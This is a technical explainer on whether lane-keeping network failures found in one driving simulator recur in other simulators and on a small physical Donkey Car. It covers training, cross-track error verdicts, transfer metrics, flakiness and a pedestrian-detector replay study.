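# Transfer of lane-keeping failures between simulators and to small physical vehicles

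## Lane-keeping networks, simulators and the Donkey Car

A lane-keeping network is a neural network that turns images from a car's front camera into steering commands to keep the car in its lane. Developers usually test such a network first in a driving simulator, where a program can generate thousands of roads and have the network drive each one from start to end. Each drive is a road test, and it is a failure if the car leaves its lane. A failure transfers if the same road also makes the car leave its lane on a second platform, either another simulator or a physical car.

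Many failures do not transfer. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a two-lane road, 70 metres long, with a right-hand bend, a left-hand bend of almost the same sharpness and a much gentler right-hand one. The same lane-keeping network drove this road in three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. The car reached the end every time, but it strayed out of the right-hand lane in BeamNG and Donkey and not in Udacity. Either the network handles such bends badly and Udacity makes them too easy, or the network is adequate and the other two simulators make the road harder than a real one would be.

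The three runs cannot show whether the network or the simulator caused a failure. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure common to all three simulators comes from a defect in the network, and they attribute a failure in only some of them to the simulator. That seems a sensible working rule, but simulators can share a flaw, and a real weakness in the network may show up in only one of them. Testers can rarely find the cause by inspecting the simulators, because they use them as finished products that they cannot debug. The cause might be a bug, a timing problem between the simulator and the program that runs the tests, or flakiness, where a test passes on one run and fails on the next with nothing changed.

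### Learning to steer by copying a driver

Lane-keeping networks learn by imitation, also called behavioural cloning. The method dates back to ALVINN, a 1989 system that steered a car on public roads. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), both ALVINN and the later DAVE, a small radio-controlled car, learned from camera images logged together with a human driver's steering. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues applied the method to full-size cars at the chip company NVIDIA. They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen and collected about 72 hours of human driving, pairing video frames with the driver's steering command at the same moment. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its steering command for each frame and the driver's, without any labels for lane markings or road edges.

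In a simulator the driver need not be human. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, used an autopilot that reads the car's exact position from the simulator and steers by a standard control formula:

steering = K_P · LP + K_D · diff_LP + K_I · total_LP

Here LP is the car's sideways distance from the lane centre, diff_LP is the change in that distance since the previous step, total_LP is the running sum of LP over the drive, and the three K's are constants. The network must produce the same steering from the camera image alone. Biagiola and colleagues then train one network on equal numbers of images from each simulator, so that the same network is tested on every platform. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, instead trained one copy of each network for the simulator and another for the physical car, so a change of verdict between platforms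 may come from the training images as well as from the platform.

Every image in the training data comes from a car steered by a competent driver. Once the network takes over, its own output affects the next image. If it steers slightly too far left, the next frame shows the road from left of centre, where the driver seldom was. The network has had little practice with that view, so its next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case: a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. A network that errs on one frame in a thousand could therefore make as many as ten mistakes in 100 frames, compared with an expected 0.1 if its mistakes did not affect later frames.

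That bound suits decisions that are either right or wrong, but steering angles vary continuously. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can compound faster. In some control problems, the error of a smooth, deterministic learner acting for itself exceeds its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. These problems were specially constructed, so the proof does not show that every steering network drifts this way. The paper also proves that errors compound much less when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

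NVIDIA's engineers had used a similar remedy years earlier. Because a car trained only on good driving slowly drifts off the road, they added images shifted and rotated as if the car were off centre or pointing the wrong way, and labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

The feedback loop may also explain how two simulators can produce different results on the same road. A small difference in how they render the asphalt or model the tyres slightly changes a steering command, which changes the next image, and the loop repeats about twenty times a second.

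Individual steering outputs are also hard to judge. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) point out in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that nobody generally knows the best steering angle for a new situation. For example, a network might reasonably take a 90-degree bend at one angle at 60 miles an hour and at half that angle at 30. Testers can, however, judge whether a sequence of outputs takes the car out of its lane.

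### DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch

Biagiola and colleagues test the same three designs as Stocco and colleagues. DAVE-2 is the NVIDIA network. Its five convolutional layers extract visual features from a single image, and its three fully connected layers turn those features into a steering value. Chauffeur comes from a self-driving competition run by the online-course company Udacity. In the version that *DeepTest* (2017) covers, a convolutional network extracts features from each image, and a recurrent network computes the steering from the features of the last 100 frames. Epoch, from the same competition, is a single convolutional network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer that holds most of its parameters.

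Studies can use the same name for different networks, so results for "DAVE-2" in two papers may not be about the same one. NVIDIA's original DAVE-2 has about 250,000 parameters, while the DAVE-2 that Biagiola and colleagues test has 2.8 million. Their Chauffeur has 100,000 parameters, and their Epoch has 26 million even after they reduced its size.

### Cross-track error and the verdict

The usual measure of lane keeping is the cross-track error (XTE), the sideways distance between the car and the centre line it should follow. A simulator can compute it exactly. Stocco and colleagues placed 22 waypoints along the middle of their simulated track, and the simulator measures the distance from the car to the straight segment between the two nearest consecutive waypoints. One road test yields a long series of such distances, and the verdict depends only on the largest of them:

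the test fails if max |XTE| > threshold

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) uses the same rule as the safety requirement for DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. Thresholds vary with the road and the car. Bojarski and colleagues allowed one metre in their own simulator. Stocco and colleagues set the limit at half the track's width, which is 2.22 in their simulator's units and about 26 centimetres on the real track. The reference line also varies. Biagiola and colleagues require the car to stay in the right-hand lane of their two-lane roads, whereas Stocco and colleagues have it follow the middle of the whole road as if there were only one lane.

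A pass/fail rule of this kind discards most of the detail of how the car drove. A car that cuts one corner and recovers fails, while a car that stays at the edge of its lane all the way passes. The results from two simulators can therefore differ when the car's paths are nearly identical but fall on either side of the threshold, and they can match when the paths are quite different.

### The simulators and the small car

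BeamNG and Udacity are general-purpose simulators, not models of one particular vehicle. They differ most in their physics. BeamNG uses soft-body dynamics, which represents a car as a mesh of mass points joined by springs, so the body deforms under load. Udacity's simulator, which the company released in 2016 for an open-source self-driving project, runs on the Unity game engine and treats the car as a rigid body. Biagiola and colleagues paired the two partly because of this difference, reasoning that simulators built on different technology are less likely to be wrong at the same time.

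Like Udacity, the Donkey simulator runs on Unity with a rigid car body. But on the 70-metre road used by Sorokin and colleagues, its result matched BeamNG's, not Udacity's.

Unlike the other simulators, the Donkey simulator models a car that physically exists. The Donkey Car is an open-source design for a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled electric car, with software for collecting driving data, training a network and letting it drive. Stocco and colleagues fitted theirs with a Sony camera that has a 160-degree field of view and delivers 21 frames a second. A servo, a small motor common in hobby models, steers the car by setting the wheel angle according to the length of an electrical pulse. The network outputs a number between −1 and +1, and the researchers had to calibrate which pulse lengths turned the wheels 25 degrees to either side, to match the range of the simulated car.

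Their track is 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand curves and one left-hand curve. At its top speed of 1.4 metres a second, the car travels nearly 7 centimetres between frames, about a quarter of the distance from the middle of the track to its edge, so a slightly late or wrong command visibly affects the driving. Unlike a simulated car, the physical car also needs its battery kept charged. Below 11.8 volts, the driving and even the network's predictions deteriorated, so the team recharged the battery before it dropped that low.

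Researchers use small cars because full-size ones are expensive and dangerous to test to the point of failure, and need more space than most university groups have. With a small car on a laboratory floor, researchers can make a network fail hundreds of times, which is hardly possible with a full-size car on a real road. Stocco and colleagues chose the Donkey Car because they needed both a physical vehicle and a simulator of it. DeepPiCar and JetRacer had no simulator, and Amazon's DeepRacer would have tied the team to Amazon's software and a different way of training.

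The small car has a real camera, motors and friction, but not the mass, speed or suspension of a road vehicle. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) caution that physical tests on a scaled car do not by themselves establish that results carry over to full-size cars.

### Digital twins and two gaps

A digital twin is a simulation that copies one specific physical vehicle. Car makers build twins of their own vehicles, but Biagiola and colleagues note that this can take up to five years and that the companies that can afford it don't share the result. Outside testers use general-purpose simulators instead. A failure found in one of these may not occur on the real vehicle, for two reasons. The general-purpose simulator may behave differently from the detailed twin (the fidelity gap), and results in simulation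 may differ from results with the physical vehicle (the reality gap). Even a very good twin doesn't remove the reality gap completely.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the reality gap makes tests misleading. If driving is easier in the simulator than in the real world, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road, and developers gain false confidence. If driving is harder in the simulator, the tests produce false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that the car does not have. Transfer studies that start from simulated failures are well suited to detecting false alarms but much less suited to detecting false confidence, because they leave out roads that the car passed in the first simulator.

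Studies use the Donkey simulator in different ways. Biagiola and colleagues use it as the digital twin of the physical car and use other simulators to predict what happens in it. Sorokin and colleagues treat it as one of three equivalent simulators. The case for calling it a faithful twin rests on a finding by Stocco and colleagues that steering angles in simulation and on the physical track have statistically indistinguishable distributions, though cross-track errors differed in the same experiments.

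### Making simulator images look real

Part of the reality gap is visual. A simulated road is clean and evenly lit, and a network trained on one kind of image may perform poorly on the other. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which can translate between simulated and real images using a collection of each, without matched pairs showing the same scene. One network, a generator, turns simulator images into imitation photographs, while a second, a discriminator, learns to tell these from real photographs, and each improves against the other. With this training alone, the generator could turn a left-hand bend into a convincing photograph of a straight road. So a second generator, with its own discriminator, learns to translate photographs back into simulator images, and the training penalises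 any difference between an image and its round-trip version. Zhu and colleagues compare this with translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original. The penalty discourages the generators from losing the shape of the road, but it does not directly measure whether a lane edge has stayed in place.

Testers call the output pseudo-real images and use them in two ways. Biagiola and colleagues feed them to the lane-keeping network in place of the raw simulator images, both in training and while it drives. Stocco and colleagues used them to estimate the physical Donkey Car's distance from the centre line (XTE), because the car records images, steering and throttle but has no instrument to measure that distance. They translated simulator images with known XTE into pseudo-real ones, trained a separate network to estimate XTE from these, and then ran that network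 on frames from the physical car's camera.

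## Moving a road test to another platform and measuring transfer

To find out whether a failure transfers, a tester has to run the same road test on a second platform. The road is easy to move because a generated road is only a short list of numbers. The car, the camera image and the timing are harder to match, and any remaining difference can change whether the same network passes the test.

### Rebuilding the road

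The list holds control points, which are positions on a flat map. A program draws a smooth line through them and lays the lanes along it. Biagiola and colleagues use a Catmull-Rom curve, a chain of short pieces that each depend on four neighbouring control points. In the standard form of the curve, the piece that runs from P2 to P3 is

C(t) = ½ [2·P2 + (P3 − P1)·t + (2·P1 − 5·P2 + 4·P3 − P4)·t² + (3·P2 − P1 − 3·P3 + P4)·t³]

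where t goes from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the formula gives P2, and at t = 1 it gives P3. The road leaves P2 parallel to the straight line from P1 to P3. The previous piece arrives at P2 in that same direction, so the two join without a kink. The first and last control points only bend the road near its ends, so a road with nine control points starts at the second and finishes at the eighth.

Sorokin and colleagues store the same kind of road as an angle and a length for each segment between control points. A road with five segments takes ten numbers, such as angles of −90, −110, 173, −120 and −140 degrees with lengths of 10, 20, 18, 17 and 15 metres. These numbers describe only the road's shape, and the platform that runs the test supplies the surface, the light and the car.

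Biagiola and colleagues reject a road that crosses itself, ends where it started or does not fit in a square of 250 by 250 units. To migrate a test, they pass the road's control points to the second simulator, which redraws the road within its own size limits. If the road already fits, its shape does not change. If a platform had to shrink the road to fit it, every bend would tighten in proportion, so at half scale a 20-metre bend radius would become 10 metres. The second test would then be harder than the first unless the lane, the car and its speed were scaled down too.

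### Matching the drive

Biagiola and colleagues set up the same scene in all their simulators, with a two-lane asphalt road on flat green ground, a solid white line at each edge of the road and a solid yellow line between the lanes. The car always starts in the centre of the right-hand lane.

The size of the simulated car affects whether its front end appears in the camera images, so the researchers crop each simulator's images differently. They also cut away everything above the horizon and resize the result to 320 by 160 pixels. The network then gets images of the same size and roughly the same content, though the views still differ.

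The frame rate determines how often the network can correct its steering. Biagiola and colleagues run every simulator at 20 frames a second and limit the car to 30 kilometres an hour, so it travels at most about 42 centimetres between frames. If one simulator dropped to 10 frames a second, the car could travel 83 centimetres between frames and might leave its lane on a bend it had managed before. A simulator can easily run too slowly by accident. When Sorokin and colleagues set up their experiments, BeamNG at first ran at a very low frame rate on one of their computers, and Udacity would not run on their Windows machine. They got every simulator to 20 frames a second, but had to use a second computer for the tests that paired BeamNG with Udacity, which they accept may have affected those results.

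The speed rule is also the same everywhere. The network chooses only the steering, and a formula sets the throttle:

throttle = 1 − steering² − (speed / K)²

Steering runs from −1 to +1, so a car that steers halfway to its limit loses a quarter of its throttle. K has a high value while the car is at or below its maximum speed and a low value above it. The low value makes the last term large, which slows the car sharply.

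Cars may reach different speeds even with a shared formula, because the same throttle may move a soft-body car in BeamNG differently from a rigid one in Udacity. The same steering command may also produce different turns. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators, and they suspect that this explains many of the failures that occurred only in Udacity. They recommend that researchers state the car's characteristics as part of the test.

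One way to check that a scenario was copied correctly is to compare the car's paths on both platforms before looking at any verdicts. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) did this in *SimFusion*, in a pilot study of a complete driving system run in a detailed simulator and a simplified one. They measured the distance between the two paths to make sure that a change of verdict would not just be the result of a badly copied scenario.

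Lane-keeping studies can check whether a road is drivable by using the autopilot that produces their training data, which needs no camera. In the study by Biagiola and colleagues, the autopilot completed every training road in every simulator, so those roads were all drivable. The roads on which a network later fails are often much harder, because a search program designed them to be difficult. If the autopilot also left the lane on such a road, the failure might transfer perfectly and still not be evidence of a fault in the network.

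### One network or several

A network often drives badly on a platform whose images it has never seen. Sorokin and colleagues used TCP, a network that steers from a camera image and a set of planned waypoints. It had been trained in CARLA, an open-source simulator of town traffic, and it failed consistently in all three of their simulators until they retrained it on images from each of them. Researchers therefore have to decide how to train the network for both platforms before they test transfer.

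Biagiola and colleagues trained a single DAVE-2 network on about 70,000 images, a third from each of the three simulators. To collect the images, they had the autopilot drive 25 random roads in both directions, so that left and right bends were equally common. Sorokin and colleagues reused this network and also trained a vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another, on about 120,000 images from the three simulators.

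When a network runs with the same weights on two platforms, a road that fails on one and passes on the other must do so because of the images, the car's response, the timing or chance. The network may still have learned one simulator's images better than another's, even if it trained on equal numbers from each. After mixed training on plain simulator images, DAVE-2 completed 84% of 25 random roads in the Donkey simulator, Chauffeur 72% and Epoch only 52%. If a network fails on about half of ordinary roads in one simulator, a road that failed on another platform has about an even chance of failing there by coincidence. A tester therefore needs to know the network's failure rate on ordinary roads on each platform before interpreting any transfer figure.

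Mixed training can also make a failure recur everywhere because of a gap in the shared training data. If none of the training roads had a bend as sharp as the one in the test, the network may fail on it in every simulator. This weakness is worth finding, but it does not show that the simulators behave alike on other roads.

The alternative is to train a separate copy of the network for each platform, as Stocco and colleagues did for their simulator and their physical car. The architecture and training method stay the same, and each copy handles only one kind of image. But even two copies trained on the same images usually end up with different weights, because training starts from random values, and one may stay in its lane on a bend where the other fails. A test result could therefore change between platforms only because the weights differ. Researchers could estimate how often this happens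 by training several copies for one platform and counting how often their results differ on the same roads, though this requires several times as much training and testing.

Using one set of weights on both platforms suits a tester who wants to know whether a particular network's failure will recur on the other platform. Separate weights better match the situation of a team that develops a design in simulation and then trains it again for the real car. A team could also train on only one platform and test on both, but unfamiliar images would then be an obvious explanation for any extra failures on the second.

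### Counting what transfers

Suppose a network drives the same 100 roads once in each of two simulators, A and B. It fails on 40 roads in A and 30 in B, including 20 roads where it fails in both.

| | Fails in B | Passes in B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails in A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Passes in A | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The transfer rate from A to B is the share of A's failures that recur in B, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. From B to A it is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Both rates count the same 20 roads and differ only because A has more failures. Since only 30 roads fail in B, the rate from A to B could not exceed 75%.

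A 50% transfer rate also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If results in the two simulators were unrelated, 30% of the roads that fail in A would still fail in B, because 30% of all roads fail in B.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues combine a fast, simplified simulator with a slow, detailed one. They consider it worse for the simplified simulator to miss a failure than to raise a false alarm, so they run a scenario in the detailed simulator whenever they expect the two to disagree.

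Pass/fail agreement counts both kinds of match. Here 20 roads fail in both simulators and 50 pass in both, so agreement is 70%. Much of that could be coincidence. If the verdicts were unrelated, both simulators would show a failure on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of roads and a pass on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, which makes 54% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the simulators cover:

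kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare. If 5 of 100 roads fail in A and 5 different roads fail in B, agreement is 90%, but no failure transfers. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Agreement and kappa require the whole table, so the tester has to run passing roads as well as failing ones on both platforms. A tester who runs only A's 40 failures on B fills in just the top row, which is enough to calculate only the transfer rate from A to B.

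The validity rate that Sorokin and colleagues report is also a top-row measure, but with a stricter test. They rerun each failure from the search five times in a simulator that the search did not use, and count it as confirmed only if the car fails all five times. A road on which the car fails in 90% of drives would pass this test only 59% of the time. When the search used a single simulator, a failure had to pass this test in both of the others, which would happen only 35% of the time for such a road. A validity rate is therefore not comparable with a transfer rate from single reruns, or with a validity rate that used a different number of simulators.

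Biagiola and colleagues compare failure rates instead of single verdicts. They sort roads into groups by number of turns and sharpest bend (a feature map), work out the share of roads in each group that fail on each platform, and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of shares:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the failure rates of group i on platforms A and B, and ā and b̄ are their averages. A high r means that the same types of road have relatively high failure rates on both platforms. Failures need not be equally common, because r would still be 1 if every group's failure rate on B were half its rate on A. Individual failures need not recur either. If two of a group's four roads fail on A and the other two fail on B, the group's failure rate is 50% on both platforms although no failure has transferred.

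### When the same road gives different verdicts

All of these measures are less reliable if the car can pass a road on one drive and fail it on the next. Suppose the car fails a road 80% of the time on each of two identical platforms. It fails both drives with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the verdicts match only 68% of the time. Two drives on the same platform would match no more often. At a failure rate of 50%, the verdicts match only 50% of the time.

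Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are. They combined CARLA or BeamNG with different driving systems to make five setups, generated 1,000 random tests for four of them and 100 for the fifth, and ran every test ten times. They call a test hard flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others. Across the five setups, the share of hard flaky tests ranged from 1% to 74%, taking the requirement with the highest share in each setup.

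The rates for lane keeping alone varied almost as much. About 1% of tests were hard flaky when BeamNG's built-in driver followed an empty single-lane road, compared with about 66% when it drove through a small town with other traffic. In CARLA, the rate was 40% for Transfuser, which uses a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands, and about 1% for Pylot, which divides the work among several networks and uses a conventional controller for the driving commands.

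None of the five setups has a camera-based steering network on an empty road. Like Transfuser, DAVE-2 uses one network for everything, but its tests have no traffic, so its rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 40%. Amini and colleagues found that their networks always gave the same output for the same input, and they suspect that the variation comes from slight timing differences and the random noise that both simulators add to each image. A network that steers directly from images has no separate controller to smooth out these effects.

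These percentages do not measure how often two drives disagree. A road on which the car fails one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one pass and one failure in ten drives, which would class it as hard flaky, but two drives on it would disagree only 18% of the time.

Amini and colleagues advise against discarding the odd drives as simulator glitches. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA and found something physically impossible in only one, where the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In the rest, the car behaved differently from one drive to the next in ways that could point to a real fault.

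Other studies discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) left the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky out of its dataset. That makes sense for training a program to select tests. In a transfer study, it would artificially raise the measured agreement, because flaky roads tend to be the borderline ones, where a second simulator is also most likely to produce a different pass/fail result.

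Before their main experiments, Sorokin and colleagues checked for flakiness by having each network drive 16 roads ten times in every simulator. The roads had up to four turns, and the sharpest bend had a radius of about 5 metres. No drive failed, and the cross-track error varied by less than 0.7 metres. The car fails when its error exceeds 2.2 metres, so with variation near 0.7 metres it could still reach 2 metres on one drive and fail on the next.

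### Roads that failed once

Most transfer studies start with roads on which the car has already failed. Some of those failures were partly due to chance, so they will not all recur even in the same simulator.

Suppose that a program generates 1,000 roads. On 100 of them the car fails in 80% of drives, and on the other 900 it fails in 5%. If the car drives each road once, it will fail on about 80 of the hard roads and 45 of the easy ones, 125 in all. If it drives those 125 roads again in the same simulator, it will fail on about 64 of the hard roads and 2 of the easy ones, or 53%. Nearly half of the failures do not recur, even though nothing has changed.

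A second simulator identical to the first would also reach only 53%. If the transfer rate to a different simulator were 40%, the change of simulator would explain 13 points of the 60-point loss and the selection of failing roads the other 47. A tester who had not rerun the roads in the original simulator would probably attribute all 60 points to the change of simulator.

Search programs make the selection stronger. For each type of road, the program that Biagiola and colleagues use keeps the road with the worst drive so far, and stops replacing it once the car has failed. The result in the original simulator is therefore the worst of many, while the same road gets a new drive in the second simulator. Repeating the drives during the search strengthens the effect further if the program keeps only the worst result. When Amini and colleagues tested BeamNG's driver in traffic, they counted 669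 lane-keeping failures by recording the worst of ten drives for each test, compared with 240 from one drive per test. The extra failures come from tests that the driver often passes.

The remedy is to rerun the selected roads in the original simulator as often as in the new one, ignore the drive that led to their selection, and compare the two failure rates. Correlations also need a baseline from repeated drives. If two rounds of drives in the same simulator correlate at 0.8 because of chance variation, and the other simulator is equally noisy, the two simulators would correlate at about 0.8 even if their underlying failure rates matched perfectly.

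Sorokin and colleagues did the five reruns only in simulators that the search had not used. Some of the failures they could not confirm may be specific to one simulator, and others might not have recurred even if rerun in the original simulator.

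## The same tests replayed in a second simulator

The most direct way to measure transfer between simulators is to run one simulator's tests unchanged in another. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this with a pedestrian-warning system in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*. According to Biagiola and colleagues, this was still the only study in 2023 to have compared the same driving system on different simulators. Despite the title, the two simulators, PreScan from Siemens and Pro-SiVIC from ESI, are general-purpose commercial products rather than digital twins of a particular car.

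### A pedestrian detector in two commercial simulators

The system, called PeVi, monitors a rectangular warning area in front of the car. A sensor measures the position and speed of nearby objects and the time to collision, which is the seconds until impact if the car and the object keep their current velocities. When an object is in or near the warning area and the time to collision is short, a camera component classifies it as a pedestrian or not. PeVi then warns the driver but never brakes or steers.

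In every test, the car drives along the same straight street and one pedestrian crosses from the right. Five numbers define a test: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. Moving even this simple setup from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC took considerable engineering work during a two-month research visit. The researchers removed buildings and shadows from the PreScan scene to make the two scenes more alike, but some differences remained. The pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman with different clothes and arm movements in Pro-SiVIC, where mountains also hid the horizon.

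NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that optimises several objectives at once, then searched for dangerous tests. It kept a population of ten tests, combined and altered the better ones, and favoured those that brought the pedestrian close to the car and the warning area, and close in time to a collision. Borg and colleagues ran it 40 times in each simulator, for 150 minutes per run, and got 400 tests from each simulator.

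All 800 tests were critical, meaning the car hit the pedestrian or came within one metre or half a second of doing so. A critical test counted as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. PreScan produced 229 violations and Pro-SiVIC 236, so by this count the simulators seemed nearly equivalent. The researchers then ran each simulator's 400 tests in the other.

| | PreScan tests replayed in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC tests replayed in PreScan |
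| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations in the original simulator | 229 | 236 |
| – still a violation | 78 | 212 |
| – still critical, but pedestrian detected | 45 | 0 |
| – no longer critical | 106 | 24 |
| Detections in the original simulator | 171 | 164 |
| – now a violation | 38 | 0 |
| – still critical, pedestrian detected | 114 | 64 |
| – no longer critical | 19 | 100 |

Only 34% of the violations in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, whereas 90% of those in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Of the tests that PeVi had handled correctly in PreScan, 22% became violations in Pro-SiVIC, so tests that were violations in PreScan were only 12 percentage points more likely to be violations in Pro-SiVIC. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, works out to about 0.11 for the PreScan tests and 0.88 for the Pro-SiVIC tests.

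Much of the gap between the two directions comes from the study counting a test as "safe" when the pedestrian no longer comes near the car in the replay. This happened in 125 of PreScan's tests and 124 of Pro-SiVIC's. Of the 125, 106 had been violations, so their result changed, while 100 of the 124 had been detections, which already counted as "safe". If a match required the same outcome out of three (violation, critical with detection, not critical), agreement would fall from 94% to 69% on the Pro-SiVIC tests and from 53% to 48% on the PreScan tests.

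Test selection probably plays a part too. The tests found in PreScan produced 229 violations in PreScan and 116 in Pro-SiVIC, while those found in Pro-SiVIC produced 236 in Pro-SiVIC and 212 in PreScan. Each simulator recorded more violations than the other on its own tests, as one would expect when a search program has picked those tests for being dangerous in that simulator.

The conditions associated with violations also differed between the simulators. Borg and colleagues identified them by training a decision tree on each set of 400 tests. In PreScan the main condition was a car speed above 68 km/h, which covered 181 of the 229 violations. In Pro-SiVIC it was the pedestrian's walking direction, combined with a minimum walking speed close to the slowest the search allowed. The only condition that held in both was that every test with the car at 72 km/h or more was a violation. The choice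 of simulator would therefore have determined whether an engineer worked on high speeds or on pedestrians crossing at certain angles.

Borg and colleagues advise testers to concentrate on results that hold in several simulators. They also recommend search objectives that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal sensor models. When they replayed Pro-SiVIC's tests in PreScan, the distance between the pedestrian and the warning area changed by no more than a metre in 87% of cases. The time to collision, which comes from the simulated sensor, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. They suspect that dropping time to collision from the search would have made the results more consistent, but they did not try this.

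These percentages can't be carried over to lane keeping. PeVi has no influence on the car's path, so its mistakes cannot build up from frame to frame as a lane-keeping network's can, which is a reason to expect less agreement in lane keeping. However, a lane-keeping test has no pedestrian or distance sensor to model, which is a reason to expect more. The same pair of simulators gave a transfer rate of 34% or 90% depending on which simulator the failures came from, so a lane-keeping study that replays failures in only one direction could also be badly misleading.

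### One road, two verdicts

Sorokin and colleagues give an example of a disagreement in lane keeping on a 70-metre road that has three bends, with curvatures of 0.24, 0.22 and 0.08. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, here the radius of a circle through three neighbouring control points. The road therefore turns right with a radius of about 4.2 metres, then left with a radius of 4.5 metres, then right again with a radius of 12.5 metres.

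The first two bends are close to the tightest turn an ordinary passenger car can make. Taking a 4.2-metre radius at 30 km/h requires a sideways acceleration (speed²/radius) of about 16.5 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt manage perhaps half of that, so the car has to slow to roughly 20 km/h or slide wide. It then has to steer from nearly full right to nearly full left within a few metres. If one simulated car brakes a little later than another, or has a little less grip, it enters the left-hand bend in a different place and at a different angle.

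On this road the car left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity. Biagiola and colleagues found the opposite on a very similar type of road, with three turns and a sharpest curvature of 0.25. Their DAVE-2 network failed on these roads in Udacity but not in BeamNG or Donkey. The two studies may not have used the same network for these examples, and roads within one type still differ in the order and spacing of their bends. Even so, a tester could not correct for the choice of simulator by treating Udacity as stricter or more lenient than the others.

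### Why simulators disagree

No one has traced these disagreements to their causes, and Sorokin and colleagues offer only conjectures. They trained a program to predict which roads would produce a disagreement, and the roads it flagged were mostly between the types that pass and the types that fail. On such borderline roads, a small difference in any part of the simulation could change the result.

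The best-known difference between the simulators is how they model the car body. Biagiola and colleagues correctly introduce BeamNG as a soft-body simulator and Udacity as a rigid-body one, but they swap the two in their discussion. Sorokin and colleagues also describe BeamNG as soft-body and Udacity as rigid-body, and *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) lists BeamNG as soft-body and CARLA as rigid-body. The benefit of a soft body in that 2024 comparison is more realistic crashes, which are not relevant to a car on an empty road. Body type also can't explain why Donkey and Udacity, both rigid-body simulators, gave different verdicts on the 70-metre road.

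Steering probably matters more. At low speed, a car's turning radius is roughly

radius = wheelbase / tan(steering angle)

where the wheelbase is the distance between the front and rear axles. With a wheelbase of 2.5 metres, front wheels that turn up to 30 degrees allow a radius of 4.3 metres, but wheels that stop at 25 degrees allow only 5.4 metres. On a 4.5-metre bend the first car can follow the lane and the second must run wide, whatever the network tells it to do. As Sorokin and colleagues suspect, the Udacity car's weaker steering may cause many of the failures seen only there. It does not explain the 70-metre road, which that car completed inside its lane. Perhaps the network was steering too hard, and a car that responded less was better off.

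The simulators' images also differ. Biagiola and colleagues compared DAVE-2's steering with the autopilot's on recorded images. For the version of DAVE-2 trained on pseudo-real images, nearly all errors in BeamNG were below 0.2 on a steering scale from −1 to +1, while Udacity had more large errors. The network wasn't driving, so the images are a likely cause of this difference. But the test doesn't fully isolate their effect, because the errors are measured against the autopilot's steering, which depends on how each simulated car responds.

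Sorokin and colleagues also looked at individual disagreements by hand. In BeamNG, when DAVE-2 was on a segment shorter than 15 metres with a left turn ahead, it occasionally moved into the wrong, left-hand lane and stayed there. In Donkey it kept to its lane on the same road. All three of their networks often changed lanes in BeamNG near the end of the road, after a sharp bend, but not in the other two simulators. The researchers suspect that the end of the road looks different in BeamNG. TCP, the network that also receives planned waypoints, cut straight across a short, sharp left turn followed by a sharp right in Donkey and Udacity, as though the road beyond were a direct continuation.

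Two simulators can give different results because of timing, even when their physics and images match. PreScan shares memory with the program that runs PeVi, so the two stay in step. Pro-SiVIC broadcasts a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not PeVi is ready, and PeVi missed about one message in five. Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC test 20 times and kept the most common result. They found that the lost messages made no difference, because neighbouring messages were almost identical. Lost messages would affect a steering network more, because the car would travel further on an old steering command for every image the network missed.

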